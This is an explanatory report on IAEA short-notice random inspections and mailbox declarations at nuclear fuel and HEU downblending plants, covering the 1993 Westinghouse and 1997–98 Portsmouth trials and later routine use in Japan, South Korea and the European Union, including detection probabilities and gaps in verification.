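On average, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies in stock, of which about 24 were still within the planned time. Inspectors left out the other 136 because an assembly that stays for two months would be present for many more visits than one that stays for a week. If they drew from the whole stock, they would mostly measure slow-moving assemblies and few of those about to leave.

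The inspectors took both lists to the cylinder storage pad and the assembly storage area, escorted by Westinghouse staff. They counted the items, checked the tags and sometimes the serial numbers, and put temporary seals on the items they had chosen. On average, they identified the assemblies for measurement about three hours after arriving, excluding visits when they left this step until the second day.

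The inspectors usually made the measurements after the first day. They did a gamma-ray check on about three assemblies, which can expose an assembly that differs grossly from its declaration. They measured about two with a neutron collar, the kind of detector that exposed the doctored assembly in the earlier example. They also measured some of the cylinders.

The work was modest on both sides. Inspectors made eight visits of two or three days each, spending 16 to 24 days at the plant in six months. Westinghouse's regular work was to prepare a diskette and a fax every working day, and to provide a stock list and escorts during visits.

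### How prompt and how accurate the declarations were

For assemblies made after February, Westinghouse filed about 80% of its entries one day after the event. Another 15% came three days after, because nobody submitted data at weekends.

Fishbone and colleagues found that Westinghouse never packed an assembly before declaring its birth. For about ten assemblies, roughly 1% of the total, it did both on the same day, which left inspectors almost no time to check them.

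Delays of one to three days still matter when assemblies stay at the plant for only four or seven days. If the plant finishes an assembly on Friday and declares it on Monday, it may pack it on Tuesday without breaking a four-day rule. Inspectors then have only one day to compare the assembly with a declaration made before they arrived. If they arrive on Monday before the plant submits that day's diskette, the assembly has not yet been declared, and the operator can decide what to declare after the inspectors have arrived. Declaring each assembly on the day the plant finishes it, including weekends, would close this gap with little extra burden on the plant.

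The inspectors compared the mailbox data with the plant's stock list and with the items themselves, and the three did not always match. According to Fishbone and colleagues, this was because the plant kept moving items during the inspections, the software on the portable computer had limitations, the inspectors couldn't reach some items, and the data contained errors. For instance, if Westinghouse packed an assembly on the morning of a visit, the previous day's entries would still show it in stock. To resolve such cases, the inspectors checked the plant's original documents and asked its staff for more information.

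These problems are to be expected at a plant that keeps working when inspectors arrive, but they also make it easier for a dishonest operator to hide a false declaration. Suppose the operator has a falsely declared assembly in the store when it hears that inspectors are at the gate. It has around three hours before they start sealing items, or a whole night if they leave that until the second day. It could pack the assembly and say it had already planned to do so that day. The mailbox would show that an assembly was missing, but honest operations produce the same discrepancy, and the explanation would come from the operator. Inspectors could ask for the assembly to be unpacked, though that would inconvenience an honest operator.

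This excuse would be much weaker if the operator kept to the residence time, because no assembly should be missing in its first few days. But the Columbia plant often packed assemblies early.

### Assemblies that left too soon

The planned residence time was seven days from February to June and four days in July and August. Fishbone and colleagues report that Westinghouse did not keep to either as a minimum, because of the plant's "operational needs". They measured the number of days from production to packing for the assemblies packed during the trial:

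| Days from production to packing | Share of packed assemblies |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1.5% |
| 4 or fewer | About 20% |
| 7 or fewer | About 40% |

The figures cover the whole trial, so they don't show how often Westinghouse broke each rule while it was in force. They also include assemblies packed on exactly the fourth or seventh day, which met the plan. Even so, a seven-day minimum clearly did not fit the way the plant worked, and a four-day minimum would have delayed a sizeable share of its output.

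Lack of space was probably not the main reason. A thousand assemblies in six months is about 38 a week, so the plant would need room for about 38 to hold each one for a week. It already had about 160 in stock, roughly a month's production. Some assemblies evidently waited for weeks while others left almost at once, probably because a fuel plant works to its customers' delivery dates and has to ship the last assemblies of an order as soon as they are ready. A residence time mainly delays these last assemblies, because it has no effect on one that would have stayed for a month anyway.

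Sanborn and Lu, who cite the IAEA's full 1995 report, describe a smaller problem. They call the trial largely successful and write that only "a small percentage" of items escaped verification because they left too soon. The two accounts may be based on different counts. An assembly that leaves after four days instead of seven is less likely to be there when inspectors come, but they could still catch it. Only an assembly that the plant packs on the day of its declaration, or very soon after, has almost no chance of being inspected, and the plant packed few assemblies that quickly.

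Which count matters more depends on whether the operator is honest. If an honest operator packs some assemblies early, the IAEA loses a little coverage. A dishonest operator would make its false declarations about those assemblies, as at an enrichment plant, and in the earlier example it needed only nine assemblies. Either group at Columbia would have been big enough, since 1.5% of a thousand assemblies would be fifteen, and the group packed on the day of its declaration had about ten.

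The operator could not have done this without leaving a record, because the mailbox also recorded packing dates. The IAEA could have seen that an assembly had left early and asked why, or checked it at the reactor that received it. But the assembly would already have left the plant, and a few more early departures would not stand out if a fifth of all assemblies leave within four days.

### What eight visits could reach

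The trial's inspections took place over 184 days, from 1 March to 31 August. If each assembly stays within the inspectors' reach for seven days and no two visits catch the same one, eight visits cover 56 days of production, or about 30% of the total. If each assembly stays for only four days, they cover 32 days of production, or 17%.

These figures are measured from the day the plant finishes an assembly. Inspectors can test a declaration only after the operator files it, so the filing delay must also be subtracted. That delay averaged about 1.3 days, which lowers the two shares to about 25% and 12%.

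The inspectors' own counts give a similar result. About 24 assemblies were available on each of eight visits, so the inspectors could choose from about 190 in all, or 19% of the thousand. That lies between the seven-day and four-day estimates, as expected, because each rule applied for part of the trial.

The share of output within inspectors' reach would rise in proportion to the number of visits. To reach half the output, the IAEA would need 13 visits in six months if assemblies stayed for seven days after production, and 23 if they stayed for four. Eight visits in six months is already sixteen a year, slightly more than the ten to fourteen that Boyer, Gordon and Jo later considered acceptable at an enrichment plant.

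Because the inspection dates were random, the operator could not know which part of its output the inspectors would reach. But the size of that part and the number of measurements still limit the chance of catching a fraud.

The inspectors measured about five assemblies on each visit, or forty in all, which was 4% of the output. If nine assemblies had been false, chosen without regard to their packing dates, and every measurement of a false assembly had exposed it, the inspectors would have had about a 31% chance of finding at least one. Only about two of the five measurements on each visit used the neutron collar. If half the rods in each false assembly had been dummies hidden in the middle, where the gamma-ray check would have missed them, the chance would have fallen to about 14%. It would have been lower still if the operator had falsified only assemblies due to leave within a day or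 so.

The IAEA could raise these figures without more visits by measuring more assemblies on each one. On an average visit, 24 assemblies were eligible and the inspectors measured five. If they had measured ten with the neutron collar each time, the chance of catching the hidden dummy rods would have been over 50%, again assuming that the operator did not favour assemblies that would leave early. The visits would have been longer, because each measurement takes inspectors' time and requires the plant to move and present an assembly.

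### What the trial did and did not test

Fishbone and colleagues concluded that two main elements of the method, the random inspections and the mailbox, had proved feasible and practical at a large fuel plant. They did not say the same of the residence time.

The trial also left open how likely inspectors were to detect falsification. The 1994 summary mentions no deliberately falsified item or declaration introduced to test whether inspectors would find it, and it gives no measurement results. It reports the residence times the plant achieved and suggests using them to calculate the detection probability for different numbers of visits. *Detection Probabilities for Random Inspection in Variable Flow Situations*, presented at the same conference in Vienna, contains such calculations for realistic schedules.

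A test with planted falsehoods would have been useful because the formulas don't account for human error. An inspector might accept a plausible excuse for a missing assembly or copy a serial number incorrectly. Measuring a meaningful detection rate would have taken more than eight visits, but even one planted error would have shown whether the inspectors could tell it from ordinary discrepancies.

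The basic routine worked, but the method was still experimental, and the trial led to many recommendations on policy, inspection procedures, the mailbox hardware and the software that prepared the data.

A Swedish trial in 1995 and 1996 avoided the residence-time problem. According to Sanborn and Lu, the fuel manufacturer ABB Atom declared its work a week in advance. Inspectors could check almost all the material in the plant except scrap and waste, and could get into the production area within 30 minutes. They grouped the material by project (a fixed batch for one customer) and relied mainly on laboratory analysis of samples rather than measurements of finished assemblies. The operator did not have to hold each finished item for a set number of days, because inspectors could also sample material the plant was still working on.

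This brought other difficulties. The operator might have moved material from one project to another to replace what was missing, and the inspectors lacked the resources to take enough samples for an adequate chance of detection. According to the report on the trial, the method was nevertheless cost-effective and the plant's operator favoured it.

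## The 1997–98 trial on highly enriched uranium at Portsmouth

Four years after the Westinghouse trial, the IAEA used another mailbox at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Piketon, Ohio, where the United States was diluting HEU from its weapons programme into LEU for power reactors. This time, scales, cameras and electronic seals recorded events day and night, so inspectors could check the operator's entries even for days when they were away. The equipment mostly worked well. The main problem was that people made many mistakes when typing the entries.

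### Why the United States invited the inspectors

According to *Operating Procedures for the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor* (Close, Johnson and colleagues, 1998), President Clinton issued a directive in September 1993 that offered the IAEA access to nuclear material the United States no longer needed for its security. Portsmouth joined the list of eligible plants in April 1996. It had 13.2 tonnes of HEU to dilute, out of 226 tonnes of fissile material that the government had declared surplus.

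Other countries could not see whether the United States was really giving up the uranium it said it was giving up. In its announcement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Inspections of US Uranium Facility* (1997), the Department of Energy said that inspections would give them confidence that the reductions were going ahead and could not be reversed. Safeguards usually serve to stop a country from secretly acquiring a bomb, but the United States already had thousands. The department also hoped to learn how to run similar checks in other countries. The IAEA had never before verified the conversion of surplus military material into a form that the commercial nuclear industry could use. In its proposal for the mailbox, which Aronson and Gordon reproduce, the agency described the trial as a chance to gain acceptance as an independent verifier of arms-control agreements.

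By the time the trial began on 1 December 1997, the plant had already diluted most of the HEU, and only 3.7 tonnes remained. At an average enrichment of about 70%, that contained about 2.6 tonnes of uranium-235, or about 100 significant quantities. Each week spent preparing left less material to verify, so the IAEA asked for a mailbox as similar as possible to the one at Westinghouse.

### Why inspectors could not balance the books

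A gaseous diffusion plant enriches uranium by pumping uranium hexafluoride gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily. At Portsmouth, workers connected small cylinders of HEU at nine feed stations and warmed them slightly to turn the solid inside into gas. The gas flowed through about 240 metres of piping, most of it out of sight in heated enclosures, to a junction where a 3-inch pipe carrying HEU met a 20-inch pipe carrying LEU.

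An ordinary material balance would have required inspectors to measure the uranium entering and leaving the junction. HEU arrived at 1 to 80 kg a day and LEU at about 39,000 kg a day. But no instrument could measure the LEU flow directly, so the plant had to calculate it. A 1% error in that calculation would have been 390 kg a day, about five times the highest flow of HEU.

Measuring the enrichment on each side of the junction would not have solved this, because the HEU raised the LEU's enrichment by only about 1% of its value, for instance from 4% to 4.04%. A gamma-ray measurement has a random error of 4% even on a stationary cylinder of LEU.

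The IAEA therefore set out to verify how much HEU left the cylinders and that all of it went to the junction. It relied mainly on the mailbox, scales and cameras to verify the amount, and on valve seals and checks of the piping to verify the route.

### Entries at any hour, on a computer that stayed on site

An employee at Westinghouse had updated the mailbox once every working day, but this would have been too infrequent for Portsmouth. Workers there handled cylinders around the clock, seven days a week, and a nearly empty cylinder might stay connected for only 18 hours. With one entry a day, it could have been connected and removed before the operator declared it. Inspectors could also arrive at any hour, and they could not have used a day-old list to work out which cylinders should be there.

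The IAEA asked for an entry as soon as feasible after each connection or disconnection, so production staff had to make the entries instead of the accounting staff, who normally handle such figures. To limit the typing, the operator supplied some of the data before the trial, including the enrichment and purity of the uranium in every cylinder.

Westinghouse had also faxed its declarations to Vienna. Portsmouth could not, because the US government classified the data as confidential national security information and barred anyone from faxing them off the site. Between inspections, the sealed computer therefore held the only copy outside the operator's control. Inspectors could not check that copy against a fax, so they had to rely on the seals around the computer and on the scales and cameras that had recorded the same events.

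### From the feed station to the inspector's list

A worker who connected or disconnected a cylinder filled in a paper form with the cylinder's number, its current and empty weights, the feed station and the time, then faxed the form to a control room inside the plant.

A shift supervisor there typed the data into an ordinary desktop computer, after entering a password, a name and a badge number. The program accepted connections, disconnections and corrections of earlier entries. It identified each event by its time, so if workers connected two cylinders at once, the supervisor had to enter them a minute apart. The supervisor could review and change each entry before the program printed a copy and saved the data to a diskette.

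The mailbox was another desktop computer, which stood beside this one in an aluminium enclosure built by Sandia National Laboratories. IAEA seals held the enclosure shut, and a separately sealed cover blocked the keyboard socket. The supervisor could reach only the power switch and diskette drive B. Computers of that time normally started from a diskette in drive A, so covering that drive made it hard for the operator to start the machine with other software.

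The supervisor switched on the mailbox computer and inserted the diskette. The program checked that the file had the right name and structure, added the entries to those already stored, and stamped them with the date and time. It was designed to then freeze until the supervisor switched the computer off.

When inspectors arrived, they examined the seals, opened the small cover, plugged in a keyboard and copied the entries to their own diskette. Software on their laptop deleted duplicates, applied the corrections, added the enrichment and purity figures, and looked up each cylinder's residence time. It then listed the cylinders that should be at the feed stations, either because their residence time had not run out or because the operator had not declared a disconnection. The inspectors copied the list by hand because they had no printer with them. Once they knew the laptop had read the data,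 they cleared the mailbox, which kept a dated backup, and resealed it.

Aronson and Gordon include a sample list for an inspection that began at 13:30 on 26 January 1998. The operator had declared that workers connected one cylinder to station 5 at 10:20 on 24 January. It had to stay there for 66 hours, and only 51 had passed, so inspectors should have found it in place. According to the declaration, the cylinder had held 16 kg of uranium hexafluoride when full, including 10.4 kg of uranium-235. Three such full cylinders contain more than a significant quantity.

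Inspectors could later use the same data to add up the uranium removed from all the cylinders and compare it with the official total the US government declared each month. The software also calculated how long each cylinder had stayed connected and how long the operator had taken to declare each event.

Another sample covers 24 events between 20 and 25 January, and the times show that the supervisors loaded the mailbox only once aday, including at the weekend. The delay between an event and its mailbox entry ranged from 12 minutes to more than six hours and averaged about two and a half hours. On 22 January, for example, workers disconnected three cylinders shortly after 09:35, but the mailbox had no record of this until 14:14. If inspectors had come at noon, they would have looked for three cylinders that were no longer there. The entries were still much faster than at Westinghouse, where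 most came a day after the event.

### How long cylinders stayed and how fast inspectors could reach them

The minimum residence time depended on the size of the cylinder and on how much uranium hexafluoride it held:

| Cylinder diameter | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inches | 18 hours (up to 3 kg) | 66 hours (more than 7.5 kg) |
| 8 inches | 18 hours (up to 3 kg) | 138 hours (more than 62 kg) |
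| 12 inches | 18 hours (up to 6 kg) | 186 hours (more than 149 kg) |

For amounts in between, the time rose in steps of 24 hours.

These minimums were probably easy to keep. At Westinghouse, the residence time could delay the shipment of a finished assembly, but a Portsmouth cylinder had to stay connected until it was empty anyway, and a fuller one took longer to empty. The four five-inch cylinders in Aronson and Gordon's sample summary stayed for 69 to 95 hours, longer than the 66 hours required of a full one. If a blocked valve forced workers to remove a cylinder early, the operator explained this in a note with the entry. Aronson and Gordon do not say how often that happened.

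Inspectors could come at any time, including nights, weekends and holidays. The parties expected entry to take about one hour during working hours (07:30 to 16:00 on weekdays) and up to three hours at other times. The shortest residence time was six times the longest expected wait, so most cylinders would still be within their residence time when the inspectors reached them.

However, three hours would have been enough for a dishonest operator to disconnect and remove a suspicious cylinder. A dishonest operator at Westinghouse would also have had time to remove a doctored assembly, but at Portsmouth the scales and cameras would have recorded the removal.

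### Evidence that did not come from the operator's entries

Each feed station already had a scale, which the operator used to control the process. For the trial, cables carried the readings to equipment under IAEA seal. A computer there collected the weights every ten seconds, stored them every half hour, and logged any sudden change.

The scales belonged to the operator, so somebody might have tried to falsify a reading, for instance by putting an extra weight on the platform. Two cameras covered all nine stations to detect such attempts and any removal of gas through a cylinder's second valve. They recorded images at set intervals and whenever something moved or a weight changed suddenly. *Verification experiment on the downblending of high enriched uranium (HEU)* (1998) describes the video system as commercially available technology that met the IAEA's requirements for tamper protection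 and data authentication. During a visit, inspectors could also have the operator weigh up to four cylinders on a separate scale, which the inspectors could test with the IAEA's own weights.

In the example from station 5, the operator declared a cylinder weighing 41 kg at 10:20. The scale's record should have jumped at that time by 41 kg plus the weight of the cylinder's trolley, and the cameras should have recorded workers moving the cylinder into place. Over the next few days, the weight should have fallen as the gas flowed out. To hide a false weight or time, an operator would have had to make the scale and camera records match the false declaration.

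The scales could show that HEU had left a cylinder, but not where it had gone. The IAEA therefore sealed the 30 closed valves through which gas could have left the route to the junction. Each valve had an ordinary metal seal and a fibre-optic one. According to *Sealing of process valves for the HEU downblending verification experiment at Portsmouth* (1998), the fibre-optic seals reported their condition by authenticated radio message to two collection stations, in case one failed. On each inspection, inspectors could compare the piping with the plant's drawings at five randomly chosen places. They could also measure the total volume of the piping, which would be larger than calculated if there were a hidden branch.

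Inspectors used an enrichment monitor from Los Alamos National Laboratory to check directly that HEU was reaching the junction. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* explains that the monitor compared gamma rays from the uranium-235 in a pipe with X-rays from all the uranium there. Measuring the HEU pipe took about two hours, but the pipes were as hot as 85 °C, and the heat worsened the detector's performance. Close and colleagues advised inspectors to keep the detector on the hotter of the two pipes as briefly as possible, and to wear leather gloves if the protective covers were too hot to touch.

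Aronson and Gordon report that these measurements had only limited success. The IAEA instead took samples from the LEU pipe near the junction and analysed them in Vienna. The results matched the operator's declarations, but they confirmed only what the plant was mixing with the HEU. Most of the evidence that the HEU itself arrived came from the sealed valves, the checks on the piping and the falling weights of the cylinders.

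Enrichment was also the main gap in the continuous record. If the operator had filled a cylinder with LEU and declared it as HEU, the scale would have shown the declared weight and the cameras would have shown nothing odd. Inspectors could detect this only by measuring the uranium's gamma rays, which they did during their visits. The operator had declared every cylinder's enrichment before the trial, so it could not have changed the figure when inspectors arrived, but it might have hoped that the cylinder would be gone by then.

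That hope would have been reasonable. The IAEA made five short-notice inspections in the 212 days between the end of its initial check of the plant's design and the end of the dilution. If the inspection dates were independent and random, a cylinder connected for 66 hours had about a 6% chance of being there for at least one visit, and a cylinder connected for 186 hours about 17%. If the operator had tried to keep 31 kg of uranium-235 by substituting LEU for the contents of three full five-inch cylinders, connected at different times, inspectors would have had about an 18% chance of finding at least one of them.

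The Department of Energy had announced random visits every two weeks, which would have meant about fifteen in the same period and a 45% chance. For weights and times, by contrast, the IAEA had a record of every day, so it could catch a false entry without being present.

### What the inspectors found

The IAEA made two scheduled inspections in addition to the five short-notice ones, and it returned for a final inspection in October 1998. The mailbox worked throughout the trial. The only computer to fail was the unsealed office computer on which supervisors prepared their entries. It failed at the very end, so the operator could not declare when workers connected and disconnected the last two cylinders. The plant apparently could not replace the computer in time.

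Aronson and Gordon report that the declarations contained "numerous data-entry errors". The IAEA and the operator used the plant's detailed operating records and logs to resolve every discrepancy except for one cylinder. Aronson and Gordon do not explain that discrepancy or say how much the cylinder held. A full five-inch cylinder would have held about 11 kg of uranium, and a full 12-inch cylinder more than 100 kg.

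Overall, the mailbox data supported the official declarations and agreed with the records from the scales and cameras. The IAEA concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the plant had diluted 3.7 tonnes of HEU during the trial.

The Portsmouth trial produced stronger evidence than the Westinghouse trial because inspectors had a second source for much of what the operator declared. But Aronson and Gordon mention no deliberately false entry or substituted cylinder, so the trial did not measure how often inspectors would have caught one. The operator also wanted the IAEA to succeed and helped to explain the discrepancies.

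### What the mailbox cost

The budget for the mailbox task was $65,000. The IAEA's proposal estimated three person-months of work, two trips and $5,000 of other costs. Brookhaven was to agree the requirements with the IAEA and the plant, buy the mailbox computer, revise and test the software, train the inspectors and write a report. The work was scheduled to run from mid-September to mid-December 1997.

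Brookhaven could do this quickly because it reused Westinghouse software, including five programs that needed no changes. Most of the new work was on the entry program for the supervisors and the reports for the inspectors.

The $65,000 did not cover the scales' electronics, the cameras, the valve seals or the enrichment monitor, which came from other national laboratories. It also did not cover the inspectors' visits or the time plant staff spent filling in forms, typing and looking up old logs. It is therefore a fair guide to the cost of adapting a mailbox for a new plant, but not the cost of verifying the dilution. The independent instruments, which made the declarations much more convincing, probably cost considerably more.

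### Prompt entries or accurate ones

Aronson and Gordon think the accounting staff would probably have avoided the data-entry errors but could not have made the entries in near real time. The IAEA chose promptness for good reason. Even a correct figure proves little if the operator files it after inspectors arrive, and inspectors can check figures filed before the visit for errors by comparing them with other records.

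Typing errors could still have helped a dishonest operator hide cheating, as the discrepancies at Westinghouse could. But inspectors at Portsmouth could settle a disputed weight or connection time from the scales and cameras, without relying on the operator. A wrong cylinder number was harder to resolve this way, because a scale does not identify the cylinder on it.

The plant could have prevented some of the errors without changing who did the typing. Staff wrote each figure on a form and then typed it into a computer, so an error could enter at either step. The entry program, whose code Aronson and Gordon print in full, let the supervisor review an entry but did not check whether it made sense. The operator had already supplied a list of all the cylinders, so the program could have rejected any number not on it. It could also have flagged a cylinder whose recorded weight was less than its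 empty weight, or a disconnection from a station where nothing was connected.

The plant did avoid one source of error by declaring enrichment and purity in advance. These figures have to be accurate, but they do not change when workers move a cylinder, so the production staff never had to type them. Boyer and colleagues, including Gordon, divided the work similarly in their 2006 plan for centrifuge plants, leaving the final weights and enrichments to the accounting staff. Under that plan, a typing error by production staff might send an inspector to the wrong feed station, but it would not change the amount of uranium in the accounts.

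## Routine use at fuel fabrication plants

The IAEA made mailboxes and random visits a regular part of its inspections at Japanese fuel plants between 1998 and 2000, and at the plant that supplies South Korea's reactors in 2007. The South Korean case is better documented. The operator there must keep each declared item in storage for at least three days, and inspectors come three or four times a year with two hours' notice. These visits take about 30 person-days a year. The published accounts don't give a figure for the earlier inspections, so it is unclear whether the scheme saves effort.

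### The right to arrive without warning

Most states without nuclear weapons accept inspections under agreements based on a 1972 IAEA model, INFCIRC/153. At a plant that handles uranium enriched to 5% or less, the IAEA normally has to give a week's notice of a routine inspection. Paragraph 84 of the model allows it to make some of these inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

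The same paragraph limits how unexpected inspections can be. The IAEA must take account of the plant's operating programme and minimise practical difficulties. Where practicable, it must also tell the state the general periods when it expects to make announced and unannounced visits. The paragraph does not mention mailboxes or residence times, so the IAEA has to agree on these separately.

A state may send officials to accompany the inspectors if this doesn't delay them. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that South Korea brought into force in 2004, a state that requires visas must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Otherwise the state would learn of each visit weeks ahead from the visa application.

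### Japan

The first Japanese plant to accept random inspections belonged to Japan Nuclear Fuel, later renamed Global Nuclear Fuel–Japan. Osabe and Okamura, in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, trace the decision to events in Iraq and North Korea, which led the IAEA to look for ways to strengthen its inspections.

Kim, Na and colleagues report in *Development of the mailbox system for OLR* that the IAEA began random visits at this plant in 1998 as a trial. It met no significant problems and asked to extend the method to Japan's other fuel plants, where it installed mailboxes in 1999. All of those plants have taken part since 2000. Operators had to declare the "births", "deaths" and shipments of uranium hexafluoride cylinders, uranium oxide powder and fuel assemblies before a fixed time each day.

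It is unclear whether Japan still uses the scheme. In early 2021 a working group of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research, surveyed national authorities about their inspections. Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues (2021) report in *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States* that eight of the thirteen countries that replied had short-notice random inspections. Japan was not among them, and it reported unannounced inspections only at its enrichment plant. Japan may have replaced the visits with something else, or its officials may have classified them differently.

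### The plant at Daejeon

KEPCO Nuclear Fuel makes LEU fuel assemblies for light-water reactors and natural-uranium bundles for heavy-water reactors. According to KEPCO NF's *Overview of KNF* (2015), slides from the operator's safeguards section, the plant holds 15,000 to 20,000 separate uranium items. It can make 350 tonnes of enriched fuel a year. At 4% enrichment, two days of production would contain one significant quantity of uranium-235.

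The IAEA rehearsed the scheme there twice in the autumn of 2006. Before that, it inspected the plant three times a year, once for the annual stocktaking and twice in between, as Jeon, Ahn and colleagues explain in *The Experience of Short Notice Random Inspection Rehearsal at Fuel Fabrication Plant*. Regular random inspections began in 2007 and in July 2008 became part of "integrated safeguards", the IAEA's name for a combined set of measures for a whole country.

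The arrangements have changed little since the rehearsals:

| Element | Practice at Daejeon |
|---|---|
| Daily declaration | Due by the next day (by 18:00 in the 2006 rehearsals) |
| Minimum time in storage | 3 days |
| Notice of a random visit | 2 hours |
| Random visits | 3 or 4 a year, each with 4 or 5 inspectors for 2 days |
| Annual stocktaking | 5 or 6 inspectors for 6 days |

The daily declarations cover five stores: uranium hexafluoride, enriched powder, natural powder, finished assemblies and finished bundles. Each entry gives the batch number, the amount of nuclear material, the weight of the container and a code for the event. The codes include birth, death, shipment, "arrival" and "return". A cylinder's arrival is recorded when the plant receives it, and its birth only when inspectors could check it. The return code covers powder that comes back from the process and finished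 assemblies that go back into it.

By the 25th of each month, the operator also declares the receipts and shipments it plans for the following month. If an assembly is missing and the operator says it had planned to pack that assembly, inspectors can check the claim against the shipping plan the operator filed before they arrived.

The operator can also send a "force majeure" notice if something makes an inspection impossible, such as a computer or crane breaking down. Honest plants need some such provision, but a plant might misuse it by reporting a breakdown soon after learning of a visit, so inspectors would want to see the broken equipment.

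The daily declarations don't cover other stores, which can hold about 270 tonnes of powder, pellets and scrap. The IAEA checks them at the annual stocktaking, when the plant stops production and cleans out its equipment. During the rest of the year, an operator could still hide a shortage in the scrap.

### A random visit

*The Status of IAEA Safeguards on Domestic Bulk-handling Facility* (Choi, Kim and colleagues) describes the routine in 2021. The operator gives inspectors its current stock list, its ledger for the stores and the weights of the assemblies. The inspectors compare these records with the accumulated daily declarations, then count, sample and measure items much as they did in the 1993 American trial. They also take material for laboratory analysis.

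In the rehearsals, inspectors used gamma-ray detectors on cylinders, powder, assemblies and bundles, and a neutron collar on the assemblies. The plant's safety rules made it difficult to sample uranium hexafluoride cylinders, so inspectors sampled the powder that the plant had made from the uranium instead. The analysis is just as precise, but inspectors depend partly on the operator's records to know which cylinder the powder came from.

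Two hours is a short time to produce the records and assemble the people who have to be present. Jeon and colleagues at the national safeguards institute, KINAC, wrote after the rehearsals that the short notice could burden both the plant and the national authority. They were comparing access times in other countries, but the notice was still two hours in 2021. The plant and KINAC are both in Daejeon, which must make it easier for the institute's staff to get there.

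KINAC's inspectors take part in the random visits and the stocktaking. They work out the sample sizes with the IAEA and check that it carries out its inspections properly. They do this with the IAEA's software because South Korea has none of its own for the plant. Choi and colleagues argue that a Korean program would make the national inspections more independent.

### What a few visits can reach

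Every item at Daejeon is meant to have some chance of selection, but that chance can be small. If each item left after exactly three days, inspectors visiting four times a year could select from only about 12 days' worth of production, or 3% of the year's total.

In the earlier example, an operator doctors nine assemblies in a year to divert a significant quantity. If it doctors them at different times and ships each one after three days in storage, inspectors who visit on four independent random dates have a 26% chance of finding at least one, even if they measure every assembly that is in its first three days of storage. If they measure only half of these, the chance is 14%, which is below the IAEA's lowest target for detection probability, 20%.

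In practice many assemblies probably stay longer. The plant's assembly store has room for 784, more than the demand KEPCO NF forecast for any year up to 2022, so a three-day wait should rarely cause a shortage of space. An assembly that stays a month has a 29% chance of being there for at least one of four random visits, though a cheating operator would avoid tampering with assemblies that were going to stay that long.

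Choi and colleagues write that the IAEA makes one random visit every quarter. If it kept strictly to this, an operator visited in the first week of January would know that no other visit would come until April. The operator's slides give three or four visits a year, which suggests that the IAEA sometimes skips a quarter. Drawing the dates from the whole year would make visits harder to predict at no extra cost.

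### Catching mistakes in the declarations

Wrong entries were a nuisance at Portsmouth in 1997–98 and remained one in routine use. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2014) explain in *Development of Automatic Quality Check Software in Mailbox Declaration* that staff at Daejeon converted data from the plant's accounting system into the mailbox format by hand. When an error came to light during a visit, inspectors could not establish which items should be in the stores, and they might have to delay their measurements until someone corrected it.

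KINAC therefore commissioned a program that checks each declaration as it comes in. It looks for events in an impossible order, such as a cylinder that enters the process before it has arrived, and for items that left before their three days had passed. It then alerts the responsible staff by e-mail and text message. KINAC planned to introduce it in the first half of 2014. A year later, the operator described its mailbox as compatible with the computer system that runs its production, which should reduce copying by hand.

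Kim, Shim and colleagues write in their conclusion that the program examines the data before the IAEA receives them, but in the process their paper describes, the operator e-mails the declaration to KINAC and the IAEA at the same time. Sending it to both at once is safer, because an operator that could wait for KINAC's comments before filing would have more time to learn of a visit and change its figures.

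### E-mail in place of the sealed computer

At the American plants, the mailbox was a computer in a sealed box. In Japan and South Korea, operators now send their declarations out of the plant. Japan's government installed a new transmission system at the end of 2001. Since 2002, the data have gone by telephone line to the country's Nuclear Material Control Center and from there to the IAEA. At Daejeon, the operator sends an encrypted e-mail from one computer, which holds a digital certificate and works only with a security token that the IAEA supplies.

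Inspectors can now study the declarations for odd patterns before they travel, such as a group of assemblies that always leaves on the third day, because they no longer have to open a box to read them. The IAEA also knows when each message arrived, so it does not have to rely on a clock at the plant.

South Korea built a mailbox for another purpose, declaring transfers of spent fuel from heavy-water reactors to dry storage. Inspectors can't easily measure the fuel again once it is in dry storage, so the operator has to declare each transfer before and after it takes place. Kim, Na and colleagues list the IAEA's requirements: the sender must be unable to deny a message later, each message needs a trustworthy time stamp, and nobody may alter or duplicate the message. The operators wanted protection against forged messages, a chance to review an entry before sending it, and an acknowledgement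 that it had arrived.

To meet the demand for unalterable records, the developers disabled the database's functions for changing and deleting entries. This stopped the operator from altering records, but South Korea's national safeguards agency ran the server, and its administrators could presumably have switched the functions back on. IAEA inspections are meant to check the state as well as the operator, so a record held only by a national agency is weaker evidence than a copy held by the IAEA in Vienna. Japan's declarations pass through a national centre, which raises a similar concern because the centre could hold them back. The IAEA would notice a late declaration but would not know who had delayed it.

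### The European Union

Eight countries reported random inspections in the 2021 survey: Norway and seven European Union members (Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Hungary, Ireland and Sweden). This is weak evidence about fuel plants, because the IAEA also uses random inspections at other places. Ireland has no nuclear industry, and Belgium's only fuel plant had closed by the time of the survey. Germany and Spain, which both make reactor fuel, are not among the thirteen countries. Calvez and colleagues do not name a fuel plant that files daily declarations, or give notice periods or residence times. Little is public about Canadian fuel plants either.

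In the European Union, Euratom inspectors, who work for the European Commission, usually accompany IAEA inspectors. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, the Swedish radiation safety authority, notes that the two often inspect together under a "Partnership Approach". Euratom draws its own conclusions from these joint visits. In some countries it also represents the state in dealings with the IAEA, much as KINAC does in South Korea.

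The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced a 2005 regulation. It took effect in July 2025, but the new formats for most accounting reports apply only from October 2028. It requires operators to submit their reports electronically. Inspectors who give a reason can also ask for an up-to-date stock list in electronic form, which should shorten the wait at the start of a surprise visit.

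The regulation requires neither daily declarations nor a minimum residence time. The standard report on changes in stock is monthly and due 15 days after the end of the month. If a plant finished an assembly on 1 March and shipped it on 4 March, the operator would not have to report either event until 15 April. The monthly report therefore can't replace a mailbox declaration, however securely the operator sends it, because it can arrive after the assembly has left the plant.

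The Commission adopts special provisions for each plant after consulting the operator and the member state. These can be stricter than the general regulation, changing how often the plant reports or adding other agreed measures. A European mailbox scheme would therefore probably appear in a decision addressed to a single operator rather than in the general regulation. The regulation lets operators recover the cost of special services that these provisions require, without profit, but only under an agreement signed before the work begins.

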